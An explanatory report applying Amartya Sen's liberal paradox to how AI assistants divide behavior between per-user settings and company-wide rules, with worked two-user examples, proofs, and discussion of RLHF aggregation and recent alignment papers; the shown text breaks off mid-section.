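# Sen's liberal paradox and the choice between personal settings and common rules for AI behavior

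## How an assistant's behavior is divided between users and common rules

The companies behind AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude decide how the assistants behave, but they leave some choices to users. A ChatGPT user can pick a warmer tone or ask for fewer emoji without changing anyone else's assistant, but cannot switch off the refusal to help build a bomb. In this report, a *personal setting* is a feature of an assistant's behavior that one user chooses and that applies only to that user's assistant. A *common rule* is a behavior that the company fixes for every user and that no user can change. A *default* is the behavior an assistant shows until a user or developer changes it.

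The choice between personal settings and common rules depends partly on harm. It also depends on how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, which is the subject of social choice theory. One of that field's best-known results is the liberal paradox, which the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. It concerns societies that leave some matters to individuals. The result depends on exact definitions, which are easier to follow with real policies as examples.

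### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 is reorganized around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged, so the definitions in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are still a good guide to it.

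OpenAI's Model Spec assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root instructions come only from the Spec, and no message in a conversation can override them. System instructions also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by user characteristics such as age. Developers are the businesses and programmers who build applications on OpenAI's models, and users are the people who talk to those applications. OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic.

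When instructions conflict, the model should first collect every instruction from the Spec and the conversation that might bear on the request, then drop any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction. At equal rank, the later message wins, so a user who once asked for short answers and now asks for a long one gets the long one. Web pages, quoted emails and other material that the model merely reads have no authority of their own. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

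Root and system instructions together make up what OpenAI calls hard rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a bomb, where the safety boundary overrides the user's wish. Most hard rules are prohibitions like this one, but not all of them protect third parties. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 the company added a root-level section that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section applies even to users who regard the assistant as a companion and might want such language. Other hard rules cover one class of users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, who cannot opt out of them.

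A developer's instructions apply to everyone who uses that developer's application. A shop can build a customer-service chatbot that discusses only orders, and a customer who wants help with homework has to go elsewhere. OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it expects those who restrict their users too tightly to lose users to competitors.

Users can override the defaults below the developer level, but some of them, including truthfulness and objectivity, only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's reason is that a change of factual stance should be easy to see. The October 2026 version keeps this requirement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should not infer that people want a slant merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. In one new example in the Spec, which thezvi reproduces, a user who described themselves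 as a committed Democrat in an earlier conversation asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer reports what the decision's supporters and critics each argue. The user can also get a partisan account, as the French report Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* notes, but has to ask for it.

Context alone can override a guideline. For example, a user's request that the model talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing, even if the user hasn't mentioned swearing. Tone and style work the same way, and ChatGPT users can also choose a base style and adjust warmth and emoji use from a menu. In October 2026 OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and let style adapt to each person's preferences. It has also committed to never letting personalization in its own consumer products override anything above the guideline level.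 Users can still explicitly override user-level defaults, so the commitment seems aimed at personalization that happens without an explicit request.

OpenAI can move a behavior from one level to another. Under the Spec's principle on side effects, the model should minimize and disclose irreversible actions, such as deleting a file. In October 2026, OpenAI moved this principle from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though according to an AI model consulted for the post, it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI has surveyed members of the public on model behavior, but its staff approve the Spec's final text and describe it as a target that current models do not yet fully meet.

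### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training. Little of it is strictly fixed. The Decoder reported that rigid rules now apply only to "hard constraints", which are absolute prohibitions. For example, Claude must never provide meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Neither a paying business nor a user can lift that constraint.

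In other cases, Anthropic relies more on judgment. The constitution distinguishes three "principals" whose wishes Claude should take into account: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Anthropic may issue further guidelines on matters such as medical advice or cybersecurity requests. Claude should put these guidelines ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

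Claude treats an operator roughly like a relatively, but not unconditionally, trusted employer. *Claude's New Constitution*, a guide for engineers by zenvanriel, lists what operators may adjust: tone, response length and format, the range of subjects, and the handling of explicit content on platforms where it is appropriate. An operator could, for example, confine Claude to coding. Users can make further adjustments within the operator's limits, such as asking for blunt criticism of a draft.

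thezvi describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference has a practical side for anyone who wants to know in advance which behaviors are theirs to set. OpenAI labels each section of the Spec with a level of authority, and a reader can look it up. Under the constitution more depends on how Claude weighs a particular request in its circumstances, so a user may learn where the boundary lies only by asking.

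### Social states and preferences

For all their differences, both policies make some behavior the same for everyone and let some of it vary from one user to the next. Suppose an assistant has n users. Let c stand for the common rules and si for the setting of user i. A *social state* is a full description of the outcome, the common rules together with every user's setting:

(c; s1, ..., sn)

OpenAI's root and system instructions and Anthropic's hard constraints go into c. A rule for teenagers also goes into c because no user can change it, even though it contains a condition ("if the user is under 18, then ..."). If the n people all use one developer's application, that developer's instructions belong in c as well, since they are fixed for everyone in the group. Defaults need no separate symbol, because a default is the value that si has until somebody changes it. Settings that a model infers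 from context also count as part of si here, although user i never chose them explicitly, because they affect only i's assistant and i can correct them.

The common rules also limit which settings are possible. If c includes a ban on partisan answers, no social state can combine that c with a partisan setting.

For example, suppose there are two users, Ruth (user 1) and Omar (user 2), and each can set only whether their assistant's answers to political questions are balanced (b) or partisan (p). If c is fixed and permits both settings, there are four social states: (c; b, b), (c; b, p), (c; p, b) and (c; p, p). In (c; b, p), Ruth's assistant gives balanced answers and Omar's gives partisan ones. With 20 users instead of two, the same feature would produce 1,048,576 states.

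A *preference ranking* is one person's ordering of all the social states from best to worst, with ties allowed. It must cover every pair of states and be consistent, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Ruth, who wants balanced answers for herself, might rank (c; b, b) above (c; p, b). But her ranking covers whole states, so it must also compare (c; b, b) with (c; b, p), which differ only in how Omar's assistant behaves. She may well be indifferent between them.

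If she is not indifferent, she has a *meddlesome preference*, a preference about another person's setting. Ruth has one if she ranks (c; b, b) above (c; b, p) because she wants Omar to get balanced answers. The term applies whatever her motive, although it sounds like a reproach. Ruth may be a busybody, or she may be a colleague who has to rely on the briefings Omar writes with his assistant's help.

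### Requirements on a collective choice

A *rule for collective choice* is a procedure that takes everyone's preference rankings and a list of available social states, and selects one or more states from the list. For example, it might select whichever state the most users rank first. It differs from a common rule, which is part of the outcome being selected. Social choice theorists study such procedures by writing down requirements and asking which procedures can satisfy them.

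One requirement is the *Pareto principle*, under which the procedure must not choose a state if everyone prefers another available one. Suppose Ruth and Omar both prefer assistants that do not end each answer with a teaser for the next one (a habit that OpenAI reduced in a March 2026 update). The procedure cannot then choose a state with the teasers if an otherwise identical state without them is available. The principle applies only when agreement is complete, so it would not rule out the teasers if even one user liked them or did not care either way.

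Other requirements give particular people a say over particular matters. A person is *decisive* over two social states if the procedure never chooses the one they rank lower when the other is available. If Ruth is decisive over (c; b, b) and (c; p, b), her preference for balanced answers rules out (c; p, b) whenever (c; b, b) is available. The opposite preference would rule out (c; b, b) whenever (c; p, b) is available. The two states differ only in Ruth's own setting, so it seems natural to let her choose between them.

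This power covers only a single pair of states, both of which have Omar on balanced answers. To have the same say when Omar's assistant is partisan, Ruth would also have to be decisive over (c; b, p) and (c; p, p). Being decisive rules out the state she ranks lower, but the outcome may still be some third state rather than the one she prefers. The definition also allows a procedure to make Ruth decisive over two states that differ only in Omar's setting, though few people would call that a liberty.

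*Unrestricted domain* is the requirement that a rule for collective choice work for every possible combination of preferences. The rule must still select a state if, for example, Omar cares more about what Ruth's assistant tells her than about what his own tells him. With the four states in the small example, each user can have any of 75 rankings, counting ties, so two users can have 5,625 combinations of rankings. Many of these combinations are odd, and some may never occur. The argument for covering them anyway is that a company writes its policy before it knows who its users will be or what they will want, for themselves or for one another.

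## Sen's theorem, worked through with two users' settings

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that even very little liberty conflicts with the Pareto principle if a rule for collective choice has to work for every combination of preferences. His condition, *minimal liberty*, requires only that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of social states. He had in mind small personal matters, such as whether to paint your walls pink or sleep on your back.

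### From one book to two switches

Sen illustrated the conflict with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Mr. A, a prude, would most like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let Mr. B enjoy it. Mr. B would most like Mr. A to have to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

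Suppose each man may decide whether he reads the book or it goes unread. Mr. A would rather leave it unread, so he should not read it. Mr. B would rather read it than leave it unread, so it should not go unread. That leaves Mr. B reading it, which both men think is worse than Mr. A reading it.

An assistant with personal settings can produce the same conflict. Suppose the common rules allow sexual fiction for adults, and each user has a switch for it. With the switch on, the stories that the assistant writes for that user may include sex scenes. Ann dislikes sexual fiction and Ben enjoys it. Since the common rules stay fixed, a state needs only two entries, Ann's switch and then Ben's. In (on, off), for example, Ann's assistant writes sexual fiction and Ben's does not. From best to worst, the two users rank the four states as follows:

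- Ann: (off, off), (on, off), (off, on), (on, on)
- Ben: (on, on), (on, off), (off, on), (off, off)

Ann would like nobody's assistant to write sexual fiction, so she ranks (off, off) first and (on, on) last. Of the two mixed states, she prefers (on, off), where only her own switch is on, because she would skim past the sex scenes, while Ben would enjoy them and she thinks they would be bad for him. Ben wants sexual fiction for himself, but he wants it even more for Ann, whom he considers prim and in need of loosening up. He therefore also prefers (on, off) to (off, on), although it leaves him without the fiction he enjoys.

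Points can represent both rankings. Ann loses one point if her own switch is on and two if Ben's is. Ben gains one point if his own switch is on and two if Ann's is. Whatever the other does, Ann wants her switch off and Ben wants his on, but each cares more about the other's switch than about their own.

Both users have meddlesome preferences, but Ann may care about more than Ben's own good. Geist's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of lecture slides on Sen's article, suggests that the prude may worry about how Mr. B will behave after reading the book. Ann could worry about Ben's behavior in a similar way.

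### Why no state is left

If the switches really are personal, Ann is decisive over any two states that differ only in her switch, and Ben over any two that differ only in his. Start with (off, off), Ann's favorite. Ben prefers (off, on), which differs only in his own switch, so his liberty rules out (off, off). But both users prefer (on, off) to (off, on), so the Pareto principle rules out (off, on). And Ann prefers (off, off) to (on, off), which differs only in her switch, so her liberty rules out (on, off). The argument has come back to where it started, with each of the three states losing to another:

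(off, off) beats (on, off), which beats (off, on), which beats (off, off).

This leaves (on, on), which Ann's liberty can rule out because she prefers (off, on) and the two states differ only in her switch. The Pareto principle cannot rule it out, because it is Ben's favorite.

| State | Loses to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (off, off) | (off, on) | Ben's choice about his own switch |
| (off, on) | (on, off) | Both users prefer it |
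| (on, off) | (off, off) | Ann's choice about her own switch |
| (on, on) | (off, on) | Ann's choice about her own switch |

So the rule cannot select any state without breaking a requirement. If Ann and Ben each set their own switch, the result is (off, on), which respects both people's liberty but violates the Pareto principle.

The cycle of three states uses only one protected pair for each user, which is all that minimal liberty guarantees. Ruling out (on, on) took a second pair for Ann. Without that pair, a rule could select (on, on) for these rankings, but it would still fail for others. If Ben moves (on, on) from the top of his ranking to the bottom and leaves the rest in order, both users rank it last, so the Pareto principle rules it out, and the cycle among the other three states is unchanged. A rule with an unrestricted domain has to handle those rankings too. The general proof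 rules out states outside the cycle in the same way.

### The theorem and its proof

Sen proved that no rule for collective choice among two or more people satisfies unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle and minimal liberty together. Minimal liberty requires that at least two people each be decisive over some pair of alternatives. Sen also considered a stronger condition, under which every person is decisive over some pair, but requiring this of only two people makes the theorem harder to avoid. Requiring it of only one person would be too weak to count as liberty for a society, because a dictatorship would satisfy it.

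To prove the theorem, suppose that some rule satisfies all three requirements. By minimal liberty, two people, i and j, are each decisive over a pair of states. By unrestricted domain, it is enough to find one combination of rankings that leaves the rule nothing to select. Let everyone rank the states in the two protected pairs above all other states. The Pareto principle then rules out all the others. Let everyone besides i and j have the same ranking as i. It remains to rule out the states in the protected pairs, and the two pairs can be related in three ways.

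If the two pairs are identical, both people are decisive over x and y. Let i prefer x and j prefer y. Then i's preference rules out y and j's rules out x, so neither can be chosen. For an AI assistant, this would be like giving two users full control of the same setting.

**The pairs share one state, x.** Let i be decisive over x and y, and j over x and z. From best to worst, i ranks the states x, y, z, and j ranks them y, z, x.

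- i prefers x to y, which rules out y.
- j prefers z to x, which rules out x.
- Everyone prefers y to z, which rules out z.

This is the cycle from the example, where Ann is i, Ben is j, and x, y and z are (off, off), (on, off) and (off, on). The book example has the same form, with "nobody reads it" as the shared state.

**The pairs share no state.** Let i be decisive over x and y, and let j be decisive over z and w. From best to worst, i ranks the states w, x, y, z, and j ranks them y, z, w, x.

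- i prefers x to y, which rules out y.
- j prefers z to w, which rules out w.
- Everyone prefers w to x, which rules out x.
- Everyone prefers y to z, which rules out z.

Again no state is left. So however the two pairs are assigned, there are some rankings for which the rule has no state to select, which completes the proof.

If only Ann's and Ben's switches can vary, their protected pairs always share exactly one state. Ann's pair holds Ben's switch fixed and Ben's pair holds Ann's fixed, so the state with both switches in those fixed positions belongs to both pairs. The pairs can have no state in common only if something else differs between them, such as a third user's switch. Some later statements of the theorem cover only pairs with no state in common. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), for example, defines Sen's condition with four distinct states, so that version does not cover the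 book example or the two switches.

The proof also uses only half of each person's power. Ann must be able to insist on (off, off) against (on, off), but she doesn't need to be able to insist on the reverse. Geist states the theorem in this stronger form, where each person can insist on one particular state against one other, provided that the two people can insist on different states and rule out different states. The conflict therefore arises even if Ann has only a right to keep sexual fiction off and Ben has only a right to turn it on.

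The argument is so short that it leaves little room for a hidden mistake, and Gammie (2008), in *Some classical results in Social Choice Theory*, has also written it in a form that a computer can check step by step. The computer version has seven cases because it treats separately some arrangements that differ only in their labels.

### Why the proof needs less than Arrow's

Sen was working in a field shaped by an earlier impossibility theorem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings into a single social ranking, which he required to be *transitive*, or consistent in the way that each person's own ranking is. He proved that, with at least three states and an unrestricted domain, no such rule can satisfy both the Pareto principle and a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives unless one person is a dictator.

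One response to Arrow is to require less than a transitive ranking. A society can make a decision without one if it has a best state, meaning a state at least as good as every other. Suppose it ranks x above y and y above z but treats x and z as tied. This ranking is not transitive, but society can still choose x because x is at least as good as y and z. Sen required only that every finite list of states have a best member in this sense. Social preference must therefore be *acyclic*, meaning that it never runs in a circle as it does with the three states in Ann and Ben's case.

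The weaker requirement helps with Arrow's theorem. Consider a rule that treats two states as tied unless one of them is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, and it always finds a best state. For Ann and Ben, it ranks (on, off) above (off, on) and treats every other pair as tied, so it accepts any state except (off, on). But Ben's liberty forbids (off, off), and Ann's forbids (on, off) and (on, on). The rule avoids a dictator, but every state it accepts violates someone's liberty because it ignores each person's right to choose their own setting.

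Relaxing transitivity in this way does not exempt a rule from Sen's theorem, because the proof never uses transitivity. Each step compares two states directly and rules one out, without inferring that x beats z because x beats y and y beats z. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) states that minimal liberty and the Pareto principle together violate even acyclicity.

One could also try giving up acyclicity. Sen originally stated his conditions in terms of what society prefers between two states, so they can be satisfied for every pair without restricting choices from longer lists. Geist gives an example that fits the book case. When choosing between two outcomes, society prefers no reader to Mr. A, Mr. B to no reader, and Mr. A to Mr. B. When all three outcomes are available, it chooses Mr. A. Each choice between two outcomes satisfies Sen's conditions, but Mr. A ends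 up reading a book that he had the right to leave unread. Geist calls this "cheating", and the definitions behind the proof above rule it out because they apply to lists of any length.

The phrase "society prefers" can also mislead by suggesting a collective opinion about Ben's reading. Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) recommends a more abstract interpretation, in which a society has arranged to settle some questions by collective voting and to leave others to one person. The social preference can then follow Ben's choice even if nobody approves of it.

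*Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, Arrow's other technical condition, requires the social ranking of two states to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow's proof uses it to apply a conclusion about one combination of individual rankings to another. Each case in Sen's proof involves only one combination, so the proof does not need the condition, as *Single-crossing dominance* also notes.

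This matters because many familiar voting methods violate independence, including the Borda count. With four states, the Borda count gives each person's first choice three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. For Ann and Ben, (on, off) wins with four points, (off, off) and (on, on) get three each, and (off, on) gets two. The result satisfies the Pareto principle here but overrides both users' choices for themselves, since Ann gets sexual fiction she does not want and Ben goes without the fiction he wants.

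Measuring how strongly people feel would not help either. Even if the points in Ann's and Ben's rankings were real gains and losses, comparable between the two, (on, off) would again have the highest total. Turning Ann's switch on lowers her score by one point and raises Ben's by two, while turning Ben's off lowers his by one and raises Ann's by two. Sen (1999) argued in his Nobel lecture that comparing well-being between people can offer a way out of Arrow's theorem but cannot satisfactorily resolve the liberal paradox. A person has a claim over a private matter because it is private, whether or not they care about it more than others do.

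### What Sen concluded

Sen concluded that "in a very basic sense liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle". Economists had generally treated that principle as uncontroversial, and some saw it as an expression of individual liberty, since no one objects to a change that everyone wants. Sen replied that with more than two alternatives it can have deeply illiberal consequences. It is hard to hold even mild liberal values consistently while taking the principle seriously, so someone who holds those values may have to give it up. He also suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices.

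Two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, accepted the proof but denied that Sen's condition described liberalism. They saw no general presumption in favor of free choice when one person's choice affects the welfare of others. On that view, neither user's switch would be protected, because Ann minds what Ben reads and Ben minds what she doesn't read.

Sen (1971), in a reply also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, pointed out that a liberty of this kind protects people only when nobody objects. It would require nothing that the Pareto principle did not already require, so the two could not conflict. (Strictly, this takes a slightly stronger version of the principle, in which people who don't care either way cannot block a change that others want.) Sen wrote that the typical problem for a liberal arises when someone wants to read a book, wear a dress or express a view and others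 think they should not. This seems right, since a setting that Ben could use only with Ann's consent would hardly be his. But the reply does not establish that sexual fiction, or any other particular behavior, deserves protection.

Sen also did not conclude that liberty must always take priority. He later proposed a way of restricting the Pareto principle, and in his Nobel lecture he described liberty and unanimous preference as claims that limit each other. He argued that setting priorities between them requires knowing which trade-offs people would endorse, and their political values as well as their desires. The rankings of the four states do not contain that information, since Ann might badly want Ben's switch off and still think the decision should be his.

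## What the theorem shows about one model shared by everyone

Ann and Ben each had their own switch, but much of an assistant's behavior comes from training that all its users share. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people pick which of two answers they prefer, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly, so one reward model, trained on many people's choices, shapes the answers every user gets.

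When the people comparing answers disagree, this procedure acts as a rule for collective choice, even if its designers think of it as statistics. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an idealized case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every possible answer to a prompt, the reward model ranks the answers as the Borda count would. For Ann and Ben, the Borda count satisfied the Pareto principle but overrode both users' choices for themselves. A model trained this way could be expected to have the same problem.

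### Mishra's argument

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra used earlier impossibility results to argue that no unique voting rule could align a model with everyone through a democratic process. Mishra then applied Sen's theorem and concluded that if developers try to align one model with the values of all its users, the model will always violate some user's private ethical preferences. Mishra therefore recommended that governments require developers to disclose their voting rules, and that developers build models for narrower groups of users.

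Sen's theorem supports this conclusion only if at least two people have private claims over what the model does. Suppose a model has three possible outputs. From best to worst, A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. B is decisive between outputs 1 and 2 and between outputs 2 and 3, while A is decisive over no pair.

These assumptions produce no conflict. B's preferences rule out outputs 1 and 3, so the model gives output 2. The only preference A and B share is for output 3 over output 1, and giving output 2 respects it. No choice of protected pairs could produce a cycle as long as B holds them all, because B's decisions follow B's ranking, and so does any preference that everyone shares.

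The conflict appears if A takes over one of the pairs. Let A be decisive over outputs 1 and 2, and B only over 2 and 3. A's preference then rules out 2, B's rules out 3, and their shared preference for 3 over 1 rules out 1.

The theorem applies to a model's outputs as it does to any other list of alternatives. If two people are each decisive over some pair of outputs, some rankings leave the developer with no acceptable output to train toward. But the theorem gives no reason why anyone should be decisive over a pair of outputs that everybody receives.

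### What a shared output leaves to each person

The reason for accepting Sen's condition depends on the protected pairs being private, although the formal condition doesn't require them to be. Sen wrote that society should let you have pink walls if you prefer them, "given other things in the society". The laws, the neighbors and the walls in everyone else's house are the same in both states being compared. Only your walls differ, so the choice seems to be yours.

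Suppose that Ann and Ben have to share one switch. Only two of the four states remain, (off, off) and (on, on). Ann was decisive between (off, off) and (on, off), and between (off, on) and (on, on). Each pair includes a mixed state that the shared switch cannot produce, so her liberty never applies, and neither does Ben's. The Pareto principle doesn't rule out either remaining state, because (off, off) is Ann's favorite and (on, on) is Ben's. A rule can therefore choose either state without breaking any of Sen's requirements. The shared switch avoids the paradox only because it leaves neither user anything to decide alone.

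The same is true of any behavior that a developer fixes for all users. No two available states differ only in one person's private matter, so a private sphere is undefined. The developer could still make Ann decisive over a pair of outputs, but that would give her power over what Ben receives, which the argument about pink walls does not support.

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) gives *private sphere* a more exact meaning by assigning each person a separate "world" and treating society as the combination of these worlds. A person acting within their own domain, for example by painting their bathroom, changes only their own world. The paper notes that Sen's book example lacks this independence, because there is only one copy and at most one of the two men can read it. Even so, each state in that example specifies who reads the book, so "Mr. A reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ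 only in what Mr. A does. When every output goes to everyone, no two outputs differ only in what one person does.

An output that everyone receives can still be about one person. For example, Ann seems entitled to decide whether a model gives out her home address. Her claim rests on what other people could do with the information, so it is a reason for a common rule that protects her, not evidence that the choice affects only her. Someone trying to deliver a parcel might well prefer the other rule.

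The difficulty also concerns shared behavior, and users can share a model without getting the same behavior from it. In Halpern and colleagues' framework, a model assigns probabilities to answers for each prompt, and the prompt can include earlier messages. If Ben's prompt includes his setting, a single model can write sexual fiction for Ben and withhold it from Ann. RLHF can train a model to follow such settings. Mishra's conclusion therefore doesn't follow merely because a company trains one model for everybody. It would have to concern behaviors that the model shows to all users regardless of what they ask for.

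### Moral disagreement without liberty

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also cites Sen's theorem, but its impossibility result uses neither liberty nor the Pareto principle. In its setup, each cultural or social group judges every action in every context as acceptable or unacceptable. A model is universally aligned in a context if every group accepts every answer it might give there.

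The theorem assumes that each group's judgments are internally consistent, that at least two groups disagree about at least one action in some context, and that a model cannot count as aligned merely by refusing to answer. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that no single model can satisfy all the groups.

The second assumption is too weak to support this conclusion. Suppose Ann's group rejects explicit love scenes and Ben's group accepts them, but both accept a scene that ends at the bedroom door. The groups disagree about one possible answer, as the assumption requires, yet a model that always ends the scene at the door satisfies both. The conclusion follows only if, in some context, no answer is acceptable to every group. Habib and colleagues describe the groups' views as disjoint when they state the result, but they don't include this in their formal assumption. With the stronger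 assumption, the result is true almost by definition, since any answer in that context will be unacceptable to at least one group.

They also consider degrees of approval. Suppose there are N groups, each of which gives its own favorite answer an approval of 1 and every other group's favorite a lower approval, ε. If the model gives the N answers equally often, each group's average approval is

1/N + (1 − 1/N)ε.

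With ε at 0.1, average approval would be 0.55 per group with two groups and 0.4 with three. If every group requires at least 0.5, the model satisfies both groups when there are two and none when there are three. Habib and colleagues say that a model maximizing social welfare would mix the answers equally. However, total approval is the same whichever answer the model gives, because one group always approves fully and the others approve at ε. Always giving the first group's favorite would produce the same total and satisfy that group. Equal mixing therefore needs another justification, such as fairness between the groups.

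Sen's theorem needs only rankings, so the cycle would arise even if Ann and Ben found all four states quite tolerable, whereas the problem Habib and colleagues describe requires groups that cannot tolerate each other's answers. Separate models might not help such groups either, because a group that considers an answer morally unacceptable may object just as much when the answer goes to somebody else.

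### Letting each user decide one query

Even without private spheres, the users of a shared model can divide up its decisions by subject. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of procedures for doing this, called *voting by issues*. The model faces a set of queries, each with two possible answers, and its answers can affect everyone. People vote for the answer they prefer to each query. Each query has its own rule for turning the votes into a probability for each answer.

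These rules have to meet two conditions. A vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely, and if everyone votes for the same answer, the model must give it. A majority vote meets both conditions, and so does a rule that follows one person's vote on a query and ignores the others. The designer can therefore give Ann the final say over one query and Ben the final say over another.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every procedure in the family is *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The proof assumes that a person's welfare is the sum of separate contributions from each query. Ann's vote on a query affects only that query and can only push the result toward the answer she votes for, so she does best by voting honestly on each one. They also prove that every such procedure is *unanimous*, meaning that if all users have identical preferences,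 the model behaves in the way they like best.

Neither property prevents an outcome that everyone dislikes. Suppose a shared model receives two requests equally often, one for a love story and one for a war story. It can write each story in a mild or a graphic version, but every user gets the same version. Ann wants both stories mild and cares twice as much about the war story. Ben wants both graphic and cares twice as much about the love story. For each story, let v be the number of points that a user gains if the graphic version replaces the mild one:

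- Ann: −1 for the love story, −2 for the war story
- Ben: +2 for the love story, +1 for the war story

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a model that picks between the two answers at random. Let s be +1 if a story is graphic and −1 if it is mild. Their formula then gives each user a welfare of

¼(s₁v₁ + s₂v₂),

where 1 stands for the love story and 2 for the war story. The factor of a quarter combines two halves: each story makes up half of the requests, and a random choice would already give the preferred version half the time.

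| Love story | War story | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | mild | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| mild | graphic | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| graphic | mild | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| graphic | graphic | −0.75 | +0.75 |

If Ann decides the love story and Ben decides the war story, Ann chooses mild and Ben chooses graphic, so each ends up with −0.25. Both would have had +0.25 if the love story had been graphic and the war story mild. Even tossing a coin for each story would have been better for both of them.

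The numbers follow the same pattern as those for the two switches. Here, though, both users care about what the shared model writes, and neither story belongs to Ann or Ben, so neither user has a meddlesome preference. The conflict with the Pareto principle comes from dividing authority over the stories, and it would arise even if nobody had any claim to privacy.

The example is consistent with the proof that voting by issues is unanimous, because unanimity applies only when everyone's preferences are identical. Ann and Ben disagree about both stories, so the condition doesn't apply to them. The Pareto principle is stronger because it applies even when people agree on only one comparison.

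The term "unanimity" can cause confusion, because Halpern and colleagues use it for something closer to the Pareto principle. In their sense, if everyone prefers one answer to another for the same prompt, the reward model must give the preferred answer a higher score. The two stories would not violate even this condition, because Ann and Ben disagree about each story taken alone and agree only when they compare combinations.

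### What pooled training does instead

RLHF also fails to find the combination that both users prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on welfare as a lottery, if the training queries have the same mix as the queries in use. The lottery answers each query by picking one of the people who supplied comparisons and following that person's choice. Suppose Ann and Ben supply equally many comparisons for each story and always choose the version they prefer. Each story is then graphic half the time, and both users have a welfare of 0. That is better than −0.25, but both would prefer the graphic love story with the mild war story. So the Pareto principle fails even though neither user is decisive over anything.

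The Pareto principle can also fail for a single prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that reward learning can score a unanimously preferred answer below its rival. This cannot happen in the idealized case, where each answer's score is set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. The parameters that best fit the comparisons as a whole may rank the answers in a unanimous comparison in the wrong order. A Pareto violation in a trained model is therefore not evidence that the developer gave anyone too much liberty.

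A developer who could measure welfare might instead maximize the total. For Ann and Ben, this would select the graphic love story and the mild war story, which satisfies the Pareto principle but overrides Ann on one story and Ben on the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this and other methods on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Maximizing total welfare would have left some of these people worse off than random answers would, as would ordinary RLHF and imitating a lottery over everyone's ideal models.

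The same researchers propose setting a minimum level of welfare for each person and maximizing total welfare without letting anyone fall below it. In their data, this removed the worst outcomes, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. With a minimum of 0, Ann and Ben would still get the graphic love story and the mild war story. Such a guarantee is worth having, but it differs from a liberty because it protects Ann from doing badly overall without letting her refuse the graphic love story.

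### Models for narrower groups

Building models for narrower groups, as Mishra proposes, would reduce some of these disagreements, since people who want different things could more often get them. But the members of each group would still share a model, and Sen's theorem applies to groups as small as two, so even two people who divided authority over their model's outputs could run into the same conflict.

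Separate models also make room for private spheres. If Ann's group has one model and Ben's group another, two social states can be identical except for what Ann's group receives, so it makes sense to say that the choice between them belongs to her group. But if each group cares more about the other's model than about its own, the cycle returns, as it did for Ann and Ben with their two switches. Sen's theorem is therefore a weak argument for separate models, because they create the private choices that his liberty condition protects, and so allow the cycle to arise. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) calls personalizing models for each individual "a genuine Pareto improvement," but for similar reasons it may not be one if users mind what other people's assistants do.

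## When users care only about their own assistants, and when they do not

Ann and Ben end up in a cycle because each cares about the other's switch. If every user cared only about their own assistant, personal settings would provably produce no conflict.

### Free choice among users who mind their own business

Keep the common rules c fixed and let each user i choose from a list of permitted settings. The proof makes two assumptions:

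- Every combination of permitted settings is possible, so one user's choice never removes an option from another user's list.
- Each user's ranking depends only on their own setting, so user i is indifferent between any two states with the same si.

Each user i picks a setting ti that they like at least as much as anything else on their list, which gives the state (c; t1, ..., tn). User i could prefer another available state, (c; s1, ..., sn), only if i liked si better than ti, since nothing else that differs between the two states matters to i. But nothing on i's list is better for i than ti, so no user prefers any other available state.

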